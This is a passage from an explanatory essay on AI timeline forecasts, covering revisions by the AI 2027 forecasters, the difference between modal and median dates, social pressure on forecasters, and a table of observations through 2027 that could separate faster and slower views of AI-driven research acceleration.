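The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later after publishing in April 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives their reasons. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Others can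 check the trend by measurement, but the horizon an automated coder would need is largely a judgment about what the measurements mean.

Reports of such changes can mislead when they compare different statistics. The mode is the most likely single year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. If an event has a 15 percent chance of happening in each year from 2027 on, provided it hasn't already happened, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that newspapers compared its old mode with its new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

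Social pressure may also push forecasts in one direction. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when expected. If he is right, ten alarmed employees of one company are much weaker evidence than ten people who reached the same view independently.

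### Observations that would separate the views

Erdil made two predictions for 2027 that outsiders could check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Testers couldn't try every game, but they could pick 50 at random. An AI that can beat only 95 percent of games would have about an 8 percent chance of beating all 50.

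Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much, so the Steam prediction coming true would be only weak evidence for his view over Erdil's. Suppose the prediction has a 95 percent chance of coming true if Kokotajlo's view is right and an 80 percent chance if Erdil's is. Someone who gave Kokotajlo's view a 20 percent chance of being right would raise that to only 23 percent if the prediction came true, but would lower it to 6 percent if it failed.

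Rising scores on freelance projects might not distinguish between them either. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agents' odds of passing a project grew about 27-fold in 13 months. Another 13 months at that rate would bring the score to about 95 percent in December 2027, even without an intelligence explosion. Results on open-ended tasks that models still fail, such as designing an evaluation that METR's staff would use, should be more informative.

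Research speed bears most directly on the dispute. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's chart shows Anthropic's models gaining about 15 points a year on the company's capability index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. Kokotajlo's view implies that this rate should keep rising. Patel reports that AI "leads" more than 26 percent of Anthropic's research work, up from under 1 percent in February, and that daily agent use by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and Sarma and colleagues caution that heavier use might only be what it takes to keep progress at its present pace.

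Apart from Erdil's predictions, the readings in this table are inferences from the forecasters' arguments.

| Observation | When to look | How it would separate the views |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats any game on Steam | End of 2027 | Erdil expects it; failure would hurt Kokotajlo's view more |
| Robots fold laundry at roughly human speed | End of 2027 | The same, and it would also test progress outside software |
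| Anthropic's index gains nearly 60 points a year | During 2027 | A second doubling favors Kokotajlo; a steady 29 favors Erdil |
| Outside assessors find a similar acceleration at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | During 2027 | Would make a cause peculiar to Anthropic less likely |
| AI substantially automates over half of AI research | Each company update | One of RAND's triggers for rethinking long timelines |
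| METR's staff adopt an evaluation that AI designed alone | METR's next tests | Favors those who think judgment will follow from present methods |
| A company would rather rely on AI than on the best human researchers | End of 2027 | Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not |
| AI surpasses experts in most other fields too | A year after the previous row | Failure would favor those who think each field needs its own data |
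| Superintelligence exists | November 2027 | Its absence would count modestly against Christiano's view, if development had not slowed |

Outsiders can check the first two rows, but checking the rows on research speed depends on the companies' cooperation because most of the useful records, such as logs of experiments and of who wrote which code, are private. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and so benefits from appearing to accelerate. A second METR visit in 2027, using the same measures, would show whether the acceleration had continued.
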